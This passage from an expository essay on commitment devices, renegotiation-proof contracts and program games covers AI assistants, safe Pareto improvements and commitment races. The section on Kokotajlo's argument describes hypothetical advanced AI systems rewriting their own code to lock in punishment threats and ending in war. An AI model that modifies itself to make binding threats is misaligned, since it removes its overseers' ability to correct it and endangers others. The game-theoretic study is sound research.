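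The court let Beatty keep his share of the profits, $27,300 in cash and 5,460 shares in a gold company, although two judges dissented. Cardozo reasoned that people who make a contract keep the power to make another, and that "no limitation self-imposed" can destroy that power. He also noted that Beatty had acted on the company's consent. Beatty had arranged to treat his payment as a loan if the company objected, and he turned it into a purchase when the company did not object.

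Beatty's contract only required changes to be in writing, but complete bans on changes are also unenforceable under American law. Schmitz (2005), in *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?*, quotes the Restatement, an influential summary of American contract law, which says that parties cannot make an agreement that prevents them from changing their duties later.

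When the UK Supreme Court enforced a writing requirement in 2018, it pointed to two international codes that do the same. But both codes make an exception when one party has reasonably relied on the other's conduct, as Beatty did.

### Whether a ban on renegotiation would help

Schmitz shows that when courts enforce a ban on renegotiation, the two parties can end up worse off in total, even if both understand the contract. This counts against the view of some economists that courts should enforce such bans because parties who agree to one presumably expect to benefit.

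In Schmitz's model, an employer hires a worker for two projects in a row and cannot see how hard the worker tries. The worker has no money, so the employer can pay a bonus for success but cannot impose a fine for failure. In one of his numerical examples, a success is worth 6 to the employer. The chance of success is 80% if the worker tries hard and 40% otherwise, and trying hard costs the worker 1. A bonus of 2.5 for each success is just enough to make the worker try hard.

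The employer can save money by threatening to offer no bonus on the second project if the first one fails. The worker then has an extra reason to succeed at the first project, and the employer can cut the bonus for it to 1.5.

After a failure, however, carrying out the threat would hurt both sides. The employer expects 2.4 from a worker who does not try, and 2.8 after paying the bonus from one who does. The worker would also gain 1 from the chance to earn the bonus. They would therefore renegotiate, and the worker has no reason to fear the threat. Schmitz's formulas give these expected payoffs:

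| | Employer | Worker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts enforce the ban, and the threat works | 6.32 | 1 | 7.32 |
| Courts do not enforce it, and the employer always offers the full bonus | 5.60 | 2 | 7.60 |

Enforcing the ban helps the employer less than it hurts the worker. But if the employer could earn 6 from another project without hiring anyone, it would hire the worker only when it could rely on the ban. Enforcement would then raise the total from 6 to 7.32.

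Schmitz concludes that courts should not always enforce such bans. The example also gives an owner reason to be cautious about agreeing to lock a clause that the other side drafted, since the lock may protect only a threat that gives the other side a larger share, and not cooperation.

### A coin toss that makes renegotiation expensive

Attar and colleagues propose a coin-toss contract that leaves the parties free to renegotiate but makes it unprofitable to try. As in Schmitz's model, the employer cannot see the worker's effort, but here the worker is risk-averse.

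In their numerical example, the worker's utility from a wage is its square root, and working hard reduces utility by 2 units. The chance of a good result is 75% if the worker works hard and 25% otherwise. The contract pays 169 after a good result and 81 after a bad one. A worker who works hard gets an average utility of 12 from the wage, or 10 after the cost of effort, which is just enough to make the job worth taking.

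The employer pays 147 on average. Once the worker has worked hard, a fixed wage of 144 would give the worker the same utility and save the employer 3.

The original contract deters this offer by letting the worker report it and take the secret coin toss, on these terms:

| Terms of the original contract | Wage after a good result | Wage after a bad result | Average wage | Worker's utility after effort |
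|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker reports no offer | 169 | 81 | 147 | 10 |
| Worker reports an offer and wins the toss | 225 | 121 | 199 | 12 |
| Worker reports an offer and loses the toss | 121 | 49 | 103 | 8 |

Suppose the employer offers a fixed wage slightly above 144. A worker who loses the toss accepts it, since it gives a utility of 10 instead of 8. A worker who wins refuses and keeps the improved contract. The employer therefore pays about 171.5 on average, instead of the 147 it would have paid without the offer.

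The employer cannot avoid this by offering a different wage. The worker would not accept less than 100 even after losing the toss, and an offer just above 100 still brings the average cost to 149.5. After winning, the worker would accept only an offer of at least 196.

The report and the toss must stay secret during the talks. Otherwise, the employer could offer just over 100 to a worker who had lost and nothing to a winner. The contract discloses both when it is carried out, so a court can check which wage the employer owes.

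In this basic version, the worker is indifferent between working hard and not, and between the two reports when there has been no offer. Attar and colleagues show that a small change to the payments removes this indifference and makes hard work without renegotiation the only equilibrium outcome. They also construct a version that allows any number of rounds of renegotiation, but prove only that the desired equilibrium exists there.

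The basic version has a weakness if the employer can add a second contract instead of replacing the first. In the second contract, the employer could pay the worker 63 after a bad result and the worker could pay back 25 after a good one, but only if the original contract pays its normal wages of 81 after a bad result and 169 after a good one. The worker would then receive 144 either way and would have no reason to use the lottery. If the employer offered slightly more, both would gain.

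Attar and colleagues propose a fixed wage after a bad outcome, whatever the worker reported, so that the payment does not reveal the report. They say this restores the result for certain kinds of risk-averse worker, but the paper does not include the proof.

### Smart contracts as a lock

A smart contract could run this scheme without a trusted person to keep the secrets, but a public blockchain cannot easily show a coin toss to only one party. Attar and colleagues therefore make the toss public and hide what the worker has bet on:

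1. The worker chooses one of three messages, which mean "no offer", "better terms on heads" and "better terms on tails".
2. The worker combines the message with a secret random string and publishes a hash of the two, a kind of digital fingerprint. The hash does not reveal the message, but it prevents the worker from changing it later.
3. The contract tosses the coin in public. The employer sees the result but does not know whether the worker has won.
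4. If the original contract is still in force, the worker reveals the message and the random string. The contract checks them against the hash and pays the corresponding wage.

Attar and colleagues describe their code as a proof of concept that is not secure enough to use. It does not hold the employer's money in advance or set deadlines, and it relies on the employer to report the worker's results. It tosses the coin by checking whether a timestamp is odd or even, and does so after the employer has reported the results. In the theory, the worker sees how the coin lands before answering the offer and before anyone knows the results.

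Putting a clause on a blockchain does not necessarily stop its owner from changing it. Many smart contracts have an emergency stop or a function that lets authorised people replace the code. Attar and colleagues mention two safeguards: requiring several people to approve each change, and delaying the change before it takes effect. The delay gives users time to leave, but a change can still go through if enough approvers want it.

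*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes other weaknesses. Operators who set the order of blockchain transactions can see a commitment before it takes effect and insert their own transactions just before or after it. Owners may also be unwilling to publish their code. If they ask an intermediary to vouch for it instead, they could bribe the intermediary to lie.

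Cryptography can prove that an agent is running the code it claims to run. According to Sun and colleagues, this was possible in 2023 for neural networks as large as GPT-2, an early language model, but the proof added a 10- to 20-fold overhead to the running time. Most systems relied instead on monitoring and penalties, which may not deter someone who can gain a very large amount by cheating once. Sun and colleagues cite exploits of this kind that caused losses of $20 million.

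### What two programs would need

Nobody appears to have shown that Attar and colleagues' mechanism works for two programs that read each other. A proof would have to address how to keep the coin toss secret and prevent unilateral rewrites, as well as at least three differences from the mechanism's original setting.

The original contract binds the employer until the worker agrees to replace it, so a worker who wins the toss can insist on better pay. In a program game, the deviator has already submitted a program that ignores the agreement. The injured side can get at most 1 against a program that always defects, even if it wins a coin toss.

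In the main model only the employer makes offers, but in a program game either owner might deviate or propose new terms. Attar and colleagues say that a similar mechanism works when only the worker makes offers, but a program game would need a single mechanism that works when either side can make them. That mechanism would also have to withstand side deals, which owners could make through other programs.

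Deposits could bind the deviator. The following calculation is again an original illustration and assumes that the owners can transfer points. Each owner deposits D points in a smart contract before submitting a program. If the log records a deviation, the deviator's deposit goes to the injured side unless both owners agree otherwise.

If the talks fail, both programs defect, leaving the deviator with 1 − D and the injured side with 1 + D. If the owners cooperate, they can share 6 points. A deviator that makes the last offer must still leave the injured side at least 1 + D, so it can keep no more than 5 − D. With a deposit of 2, that is 3 points, the same as it would get by complying. A slightly larger deposit therefore deters the deviator even if it always makes the last offer.

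If the check catches a deviation only with probability c, the deposit has to be at least 2/c, or about 2.2 when c is 90%. Each owner must be unable to withdraw its deposit alone, so the smart contract must not have an emergency stop or upgrade function that one owner controls.

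## Using programs that renegotiate by design

Deposits and penances can protect a threat, but any threat may still fail to deter. If two programs both dare in Chicken, they collide and both owners get nothing. Some researchers see renegotiation as a remedy for failed threats and build it into programs from the start.

### Improving on an unknown default

Two players in Chicken could avoid a collision by agreeing in advance on how to play, but a player who expects the other to yield has no reason to compromise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that both players may expect the other to yield. Neither will then accept even a coin toss to decide who yields. A player might also claim to expect the other to yield just to pressure them.

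A safe Pareto improvement avoids this dispute. It is a change to all players' strategies that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever the original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea for players who send representatives and cannot put probabilities on how those representatives will play. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory. They could tell their representatives to accept a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

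Sauerberg and Oesterheld work through a version of Chicken in which player 2 has a third option, to concede. If player 2 concedes, player 1 gets 8 points and player 2 gets none. Player 2 always does better by yielding, so it would never concede without an agreement. But the players can use the 8 points to improve every other outcome.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
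|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 yields | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 yields, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Under the agreement, each player writes "dare" or "yield" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices at the same time. They have already committed to what they will do for each combination. If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "yield", player 2 concedes and player 1 hands over 3 of its 8 points. If both write "dare", they randomise between colliding and both yielding.

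Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives are the same as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players will therefore make the same choices. Neither player can lose by agreeing, whatever those choices are.

The same method fails for the Chicken table used earlier. Mutual yielding already gives the highest total, 6 points, so its payoffs have to stay at 3 each. A rescaling that keeps 3 fixed and lowers neither 4 nor 1 leaves every payoff unchanged. Renegotiation can still help because it replaces only the bad outcomes, although this also changes the players' incentives.

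### A program with a fallback

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé use programs that renegotiate to build safe Pareto improvements. Each program's owner has beliefs about which program the other side will submit, and chooses the program with the highest expected payoff. The result is a subjective equilibrium, in which every program is the best choice given its owner's beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong.

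One example is the Scheduling Game, in which two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. The people meet only if the assistants choose the same slot.

| Scheduling Game | Player 2 chooses slot 1 | Player 2 chooses slot 2 | Player 2 chooses slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

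Suppose each owner thinks the other will probably submit an accommodating program. Such a program chooses the other owner's favourite slot if the opponent's code is simply "always choose my owner's favourite slot", and otherwise chooses its own owner's favourite. The best reply is to submit that simple code. If both owners reason this way, one program chooses slot 1, the other chooses slot 2, and each owner gets 0.

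A renegotiation program contains the program its owner would otherwise have submitted, called the default program. It also contains a renegotiation function, a rule that replaces some outcomes with others that are at least as good for both players. It runs as follows:

1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it is not, run the default program against it and stop.
2. If it is, work out which actions the two default programs would choose against each other.
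3. Apply both sides' renegotiation functions to those actions and check whether they give the same replacement.
4. If they do, play this side's part of the replacement.
5. If they do not, play this side's part of the default outcome.

Suppose player 1's default program always chooses slot 1, and its renegotiation function replaces any mismatch with slot 3 for both players. The table shows how it fares against four programs from player 2.

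| Player 2's default program | Player 2's renegotiation function | Slots played | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slot 2 | None | 1 and 2 | 0, 0 |
| Always slot 2 | Replaces a mismatch with slot 3 | 3 and 3 | 1, 1 |
| Always slot 2 | Replaces a mismatch with slot 2 | 1 and 2 | 0, 0 |
| Always slot 1 | Replaces a mismatch with slot 3 | 1 and 1 | 3, 1 |

The routine never lowers Player 1's payoff in these cases, and it adds a point in the second. Player 1 also keeps its original demand and still gets 3 from an opponent that gives way.

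### Whether an owner would add the routine

DiGiovanni and colleagues first show that renegotiation programs can produce any improvement that a renegotiation function describes. If the same function is added to both players' default programs, the programs will recognise each other and agree on the improvement it describes, so neither owner can end up worse off than under the defaults. This result, their Proposition 1, follows directly from the definitions, but it does not show that an owner deciding alone would want to add the function.

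Proposition 2 concerns subjective equilibria in which some owner's program does not renegotiate. If such an owner adds a renegotiation routine and keeps the old program as the default, the result is still a subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs. An owner who prefers to renegotiate when the expected payoffs are equal will therefore always do so.

The proof compares the new program with the old one against every opponent that the owner considers possible:

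- If the opponent does not renegotiate, the new program runs its default, and the payoff is the same as before.
- If the opponent renegotiates but wants a different replacement, both sides play their defaults, and the payoff is again the same.
- If both want the same replacement, the owner gets at least as much as before.

The first two cases assume that nobody punishes renegotiation. When two programs do not reach a new outcome together, each must treat a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat the default program inside it. DiGiovanni and colleagues find this plausible because a renegotiation program behaves just like its default program towards an opponent that does not renegotiate, so the opponent has no obvious reason to respond differently.

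Programs that compare texts can violate this assumption by accident. Suppose player 2 submits CliqueBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and player 1 submits CliqueBot with a renegotiation routine added. Player 1's default program finds CliqueBot's text and cooperates. Player 2's program finds extra code and defects, so player 1 gets 0 instead of 3. The accommodating program in the Scheduling Game has the same weakness if it checks for an exact text. It would give way to "always slot 1" but not to the same program with a routine attached, and player 1 would again get 0 instead of 3.

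Owners who use exact-match clauses therefore have to include the routine in the text they agree on. Clauses based on proofs or simulation could in principle ignore it, as they ignore other harmless edits.

### The Pareto meet minimum

Proposition 2 gives each owner a reason to use some renegotiation function, but not necessarily the same function. Player 1 may want to replace any mismatch with slot 1, while player 2 wants slot 2. They then disagree about the replacement, as they did about the original meeting, and still get 0 each. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI (safe Pareto improvement) selection problem.

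DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution based on the Pareto meet minimum, a term they take from the economist Matthew Rabin. It consists of the lowest payoff each player gets in any efficient outcome. In a bargaining problem, each player's payoff in it is roughly what they get by conceding completely. The table adds original calculations for the two games used throughout.

| Game | Main efficient outcomes | Pareto meet minimum | Payoffs if neither side gives way |
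|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken | (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | (5, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 5) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A guarantee of the Pareto meet minimum would be worth 1 point to each player in the Scheduling Game and in Chicken. It would be worth nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player can already secure 1 point by defecting.

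To reach this guarantee, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program accept a whole set of replacements instead of a single one. They call the method conditional set-valued renegotiation:

1. The programs recognise each other and work out the default outcome, as before.
2. Each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead. All of them must be at least as good for both players as the default, and the list can depend on how the other program makes its own list.
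3. If the lists do not overlap, both programs play the default outcome.
4. If they do overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on for both players.

A player can use a list to keep its best outcome available without insisting on it. In the Scheduling Game, player 1 can list slot 1 along with every outcome that is worse for both players than slot 1. It then gets a payoff of 3 if player 2 is generous, and may still get something otherwise.

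Suppose the programs would otherwise end up with (0, 0). Player 1 can safely add every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 between 1 and 3, using a lottery between slots 1 and 3 where necessary. Player 2 can likewise add every outcome that gives player 1 exactly 1 and player 2 between 1 and 3. The only outcome they both add is (1, 1), so their lists now overlap even if the players agree on nothing else.

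Player 1 takes little risk by adding these outcomes because none of them gives player 2 more than it would get by conceding slot 1. Player 2 therefore has no reason to bargain harder in response. If player 1 also listed a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each, player 2 might remove slot 1 from its own list to make the toss more likely. Player 1 could then get 2 instead of 3.

The lists have to depend on the other program for a similar reason. Suppose player 1 would have reached an outcome against some opponent worth 1.5 to itself and 0.5 to player 2. If player 1 listed (1, 1) against every opponent, the shared rule might pick that instead, and player 1 would lose half a point. Against this opponent, it should add only outcomes that give it at least 1.5.

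Theorem 3 applies to any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than its Pareto meet minimum. It guarantees that if every player extends its list in this way, the result is another subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs, and every player gets at least its minimum. The theorem needs a version of the assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation. It also assumes that if one player adds these outcomes, the others' only response is to add some of the same outcomes to their own lists.

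The players must also use the same rule to pick an outcome from the overlap. If outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the current pick are added to the overlap, the rule's new pick must not leave anyone worse off. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare choosing the rule to choosing a programming language. The players have to make the same choice but have nothing to bargain over, because they could adjust their lists to get the same outcome under any rule.

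### Why the guarantee stops there

More rounds of renegotiation do not necessarily help, even if every round must make both players better off. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that bargaining problems always have subjective equilibria whose outcomes are barely above the Pareto meet minimum.

The reason is that each player may expect the other to give way in the end. In the Scheduling Game, suppose player 1 is fairly sure that player 2 will accept an outcome worth 2.9 to player 1 and 1.1 to player 2. Player 1 then has no reason to let player 2 have more than 1.1, and spreads this small concession over the available rounds. If player 2 expects the same of player 1, they finish with at most 1.1 each, whereas a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would have given them 2 each.

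Both players' beliefs are wrong in this example, but the definition of a subjective equilibrium allows this. A theorem with a stronger guarantee would need stronger assumptions about what the players expect of each other.

### How this fits with repeated-game theory

In repeated games, the prospect of renegotiation can destroy cooperation, while in DiGiovanni and colleagues' model an owner never loses by being willing to renegotiate. These results concern different questions. Proposition 2 and Theorem 3 compare the programs an owner could use, holding fixed its beliefs about the other side, whereas tests of renegotiation-proofness concern how the other side will behave if it expects a punishment to be cancelled.

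An original example shows how both can be true. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose a check detects 75% of player 2's deviations, and player 1's program cooperates when the check misses one. Player 1 can submit a program that always punishes a detected deviation, or one that responds by renegotiating back to mutual cooperation.

| Player 1's program | Player 2 complies | Player 2 deviates |
|---|---|---|
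| Punishes | 3, 3 | 0.75, 2 |
| Renegotiates | 3, 3 | 2.25, 3.5 |

If player 1 treats the chance of a deviation as fixed, renegotiating is at least as good as punishing, whatever that chance is. But if player 2 knows which program it will face, it complies if the program punishes and deviates if the program renegotiates. Player 1 then gets 3 by punishing and 2.25 by renegotiating.

The renegotiation program in DiGiovanni and colleagues' model has some protection against this. It finds the default outcome by running the two default programs against each other, so player 2's default program cannot detect the renegotiation routine and become more aggressive in response. But player 2 may still choose a more aggressive default program because it expects player 1 to renegotiate. The theorems take beliefs as given, so they don't account for this.

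The choice of fallback matters too. In the example, a deviator that player 1 catches gets 3, as much as it would have got by complying. The additions used in Theorem 3 give a deviator much less. Starting from mutual defection, which gives each side 1, the injured owner would add only outcomes that leave the deviator with exactly 1. All of these outcomes deter deviation as well as mutual defection does, and the best of them for the injured owner is the harshest penance that a deviator would accept in a single encounter. But if both owners add only outcomes of this kind, their lists overlap only at (1, 1), and they are left with mutual defection.

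The same approach helps a punishment clause more in Chicken. Suppose the programs yield to an exact match and fall back on (1, 1) if both would otherwise dare. They can reach (1, 1) by using a shared random draw to yield together one time in three. A deviator then gets 1 instead of 3, so it still prefers to comply. The injured owner also gets 1, the same as by yielding, so it no longer gains by dropping the clause alone.

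This works only if the deviator's program also has the fallback. A deviator that can freeze a simple darer has no reason to include the fallback, because the injured owner would yield to the frozen program. The fallback also reduces the loss from daring.

### What remains unsettled

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that programs can read each other precisely and recognise a renegotiation routine, and that players know each other's payoffs and are willing to take part in a program game. All three worked on the paper at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems. In April 2026, the organisation published a research agenda that lists several other conditions it regards as open.

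One assumption is that the players commit independently of each other. The agenda mentions unpublished work suggesting that the main argument does not need this assumption, but that work has not yet been fully checked. A player that announces its program first may influence what the other submits, as player 1 could in the example above.

The assumption about punishment is also open to dispute. The Center on Long-Term Risk defends it by considering a player that offers a fallback only to opponents that do not bargain harder against players who renegotiate. An opponent that bargained harder would lose the fallback, which would defeat the purpose of bargaining harder. But this defense requires the opponent to respond to the details of the offer. The opponent might consider only whether the other player renegotiates at all, perhaps for fear that other players could exploit a more detailed response.

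The published method lacks this condition. It offers the fallback to any program that uses conditional set-valued renegotiation, so an opponent has little to lose by demanding more. According to the agenda, this part of the algorithm needs reworking. A conditional offer would probably solve the problem, but this has not been confirmed formally.

A conditional offer would depend on player 1 being able to verify that player 2's program would have made the same demand if player 1 had refused to renegotiate. The agenda calls this property participation independence. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, simultaneous submission and the structure of the renegotiation program ensure it, but an AI system whose behaviour is hard to predict from its code might not be able to prove that it has this property.

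Some researchers favour a stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, which requires a player to make the same demand it would have made had it known in advance that the other side would not renegotiate. For example, a player might demand 60% of a resource whether or not the other side renegotiates, but would have demanded only 50% had it known the other side would refuse. This player meets the first condition but not the stricter one. The deviator in the Prisoner's Dilemma example also fails the stricter condition, because it deviates only when it expects player 1 to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk has not decided whether the stricter condition is necessary.

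Researchers are also studying surrogate goals, which might be easier to verify. An agent designs its successor to care about something the agent itself does not value, so that others threaten that instead. If a threat fails and the other side carries it out, the original agent loses nothing it values. The other side would only have to verify the change of goal, not how the successor would have acted in other circumstances. But the method may work only if the agent adopts the goal before making any other commitments. If it fixes its demands first, it can demand more without caring about the threats that follow.

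## Deciding when to stop rewriting: commitment races

In Chicken, an owner who can still rewrite its program will yield to an opponent whose program is frozen to dare, so each owner gains by freezing a daring program first. If the slower owner sees the freeze in time, it yields and nobody crashes. But if both owners, afraid of being second, freeze before either has seen what the other did, both programs dare and neither owner can prevent the crash, which is the worst outcome for both.

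### Kokotajlo's argument

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger for agents it calls consequentialists, which choose actions only for their expected consequences. These agents ignore how their options came about, so they give in even when someone has deliberately made that the least bad choice. Kokotajlo calls them cowards for this, and also bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate.

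Reputation usually limits this behaviour. A pupil who hands over lunch money today can expect the bully to return tomorrow, so even a consequentialist may refuse. The argument concerns cases where reputation fails to do this because the stakes are too high or reputation matters too little.

Being "first" in such a race depends on what each agent knows when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that commits before learning what the other is bound to do cannot be influenced by it, and the other will adapt if it learns of this commitment before making its own. Each agent therefore gains by committing while it still knows little, even though all of them would do better if everyone first learned more about the world and each other.

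*The Commitment Races problem* describes two advanced AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both standard ways to define a reasonable division, but they can conflict. Suppose two agents have to divide 100 units of a resource, agent 2 can use at most 50 of them, and neither gets anything without an agreement. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each agent 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, so agent 1 receives about 67 units and agent 2 about 33. If agent 1 commits to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and agent 2 to the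 Nash solution, they demand about 117 units in total, and each regards the other as demanding more than its fair share.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that no intelligent system would make such a foolish commitment. He replies that the race pushes agents to commit before they are wise enough to see the problem. Another objection is that people rarely carry out costly threats. He answers that an AI system could bind itself much more easily than a person can, by altering its code, and that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against. He held these claims weakly and was unsure whether the problem was a big one, though in September 2020 he added that it was among the most important things to think about.

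### The race in Chicken

The following calculation is an original illustration. Both owners start with the exact-match program, which yields to a copy of itself and dares against anything else. Each owner then decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to freeze a program that always dares or to wait. An owner who waits reads the other's program and yields if it is frozen and always dares.

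| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Player 1 freezes | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

These payoffs are the same as in Chicken, with waiting corresponding to yielding and freezing to daring, so the option to freeze has only moved the standoff to an earlier stage.

If the other side freezes with probability p, freezing pays 4(1 − p) and waiting pays p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p. These are equal when p is one half, so in the symmetric equilibrium each owner freezes half the time. They crash a quarter of the time, and each expects 2 points, compared with 3 if both had waited.

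There are also two asymmetric equilibria, in which one owner always freezes and the other always waits. Nobody crashes, and the payoffs are 4 and 1. But the owners need some way to know who has which role, such as a known difference in how quickly they can freeze. Otherwise, each may expect to be the one who gets 4.

### Renegotiating after a crash

Owners could soften a crash by including a renegotiation routine in their programs before they freeze them. Suppose that when two frozen programs would both dare, the routine succeeds with probability r and gives each owner m points instead of 0. Freezing now pays 4(1 − p) + prm, while waiting still pays 3 − 2p. In the symmetric equilibrium,

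p = 1/(2 − rm),

until rm reaches 1. From then on, both owners always freeze.

| Expected payoff after a crash, rm | Chance that each owner freezes | Each owner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

With r = 1 and m = 1, both owners always freeze and each gets 1, half of what they would expect without renegotiation. A less painful crash makes freezing more attractive, and the additional crashes lose the owners more than the routine saves them. When rm is between 1 and 3, renegotiation turns the race from a game of Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each owner does better by freezing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither froze.

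Both owners gain from a reliable routine only if m is above 2. A fair coin toss to decide who yields would meet this condition, since it is worth 2.5 to each owner, but the fallback of (1, 1), which corresponds to the Pareto meet minimum in Chicken, would not.

This does not contradict the theorems of DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, which hold each owner's beliefs fixed. If an owner believes that the other side freezes half the time, adding a routine with r = 1 and m = 1 raises the owner's expected payoff for freezing from 2 to 2.5, so the owner is right to add it. The loss occurs because the other side expects the routine and freezes more often. If both owners' chance of freezing stayed at one half, each would expect 2.25 points, more than without the routine. Foreknowledge independence, which forbids demands that depend on expecting the other side to renegotiate, would rule out this increase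 in freezing.

Detecting a freeze faster has a similar effect. Suppose both owners try to freeze, each is equally likely to be first, and with probability v the slower one notices in time to yield. Each then expects 2.5v from a race, and this value replaces rm in the formula. At v = 0.4, both always race and expect only 1 point. Perfect detection prevents every crash, but both owners still race, and each expects 2.5 instead of the 3 they would get if both waited.

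### Races in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an owner has no reason to rush to freeze a program that always defects. If player 2 freezes one, player 1 keeps its CliqueBot and both get 1, whereas player 2 would have got 3 by waiting.

Owners can still race to make the last offer. Suppose one owner freezes the kind of final demand described earlier: its program defects with probability q against a program that is certain to cooperate, and always defects against any other. An owner who has waited accepts if q is below two thirds. The first owner then gets 3 + 2q and the second gets 3 − 3q, as in the penance lottery. If both owners freeze such demands, neither program is certain to cooperate, so both defect.

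By the same method as before, each owner freezes with probability 2q/(2 − q) in the symmetric equilibrium. With a demand of q = 1/3, each freezes 40% of the time and expects 2.6 points. As q approaches two thirds, both almost always freeze and get about 1 point each. Greedier demands therefore leave both owners worse off, even in a game where a simple threat to defect achieves nothing.

### Freezing a conditional program

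One proposed answer is to freeze a program that responds to the other side's commitments. If player 1 freezes the exact-match program in Chicken and player 2 sees this in time, player 2 does best to submit a copy, and both get 3. They also get 3 each if both freeze this program at the same moment, so rushing to commit does no harm as long as both choose the same program text.

However, two owners who freeze slightly different versions crash, as do an exact-match program and a darer. If the other side freezes a darer with probability p and otherwise matches, a frozen exact-match program earns 3(1 − p), which is less than the 3 − 2p from waiting. Freezing beats waiting only if the other side reads the frozen program early enough to be deterred, so freezing can itself start a race.

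*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unilateral commitment devices, which one agent can use alone, from multilateral ones, which need several agents' consent. It suggests that most conditional commitment devices in society may be multilateral. It also describes the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which US states promise all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same. A state can sign early without much risk because its promise has no effect until enough others join.

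Owners in Chicken could use a similar rule, under which a freeze takes effect only when both have signed the same program. An owner who signs early remains free to yield if the other side freezes a darer instead. That freedom makes signing safe, but it also prevents the signature from deterring a darer.

The computer that accepts the programs could prevent the race by refusing early freezes and closing submissions for both owners at once. Neither owner could then read the other's frozen program, see that it will dare, and yield to it. An exact-match clause would be as firm as in Tennenholtz's model. Both owners would have to trust the computer and be unable to bypass it. An owner might still bind itself elsewhere, for example through a contract that fines it for yielding.

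### Refusing to reward early threats

Another answer is to give in to a threat just rarely enough that the other player gains nothing by making it. In Chicken, the owner can yield to a frozen darer at most three quarters of the time. The same limit applies to an owner who might not get the chance to rewrite. The table shows player 1's payoff first.

| Player 1's program | Against a copy of itself | Against a frozen darer |
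|---|---|---|
| Player 1 can rewrite it freely | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Frozen, always dares against a darer | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Frozen, yields to a darer three quarters of the time | 3, 3 | 0.75, 3 |

With the partial refusal, an agent loses only a quarter of a point when deterrence fails, rather than the full point it would lose with a complete refusal. Partial refusal also limits the damage from honest disagreements about fairness. When dividing the 100 units, agent 2 could accept agent 1's demand for 67 slightly less than three quarters of the time. Agent 1 would then expect slightly less than 50, so it would gain nothing by insisting. But about a quarter of such negotiations would fail, even if agent 1 sincerely believed that it was asking for its fair share.

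The policy has the same weakness as any other threat in Chicken. Once an owner faces a frozen darer, it gets 1 by yielding for certain and only 0.75 by following the policy, so it would rewrite its program. The policy is credible only if it is frozen too, which makes it another early commitment.

It also cannot deter an agent that committed before learning about it. An agent that expected most others to give in may already have frozen its demand when it meets one that refuses. Pointing out that the threat was irrational after the fact doesn't help, because the agent chose it based on what it expected beforehand. The other side may even see its own inflexibility as a principled refusal to be exploited.

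### Commitments that stay open to revision

An agent could instead commit early but leave room to learn. The best-developed proposal builds on the updateless agent, which follows the plan that looked best at the start even if later information makes another action more attractive. Such an agent is hard to threaten. According to *The Commitment Races problem*, becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have a strong incentive to do it early.

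In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what such an agent should do when it discovers a possibility it had never considered, as opposed to learning which of several known possibilities is true. Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and an opponent who perfectly predicts her policy and then moves first. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if they crash.

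A normal opponent dares only if he predicts that Alice will swerve. She can make him swerve, and get 0, by planning to dare whatever he does. But some opponents may be "crazy" and always dare. If Alice thinks the chance of meeting one is above 10%, she should plan to swerve when she sees the opponent dare, because she would lose more than 1 on average by always daring.

Now suppose Alice has committed to daring without ever having thought of crazy opponents. She sees her opponent dare, which she had believed impossible, and realises that he might be crazy. There are two ways for her to remain updateless:

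- If she is closed-minded, she ignores the discovery, keeps to her plan and crashes.
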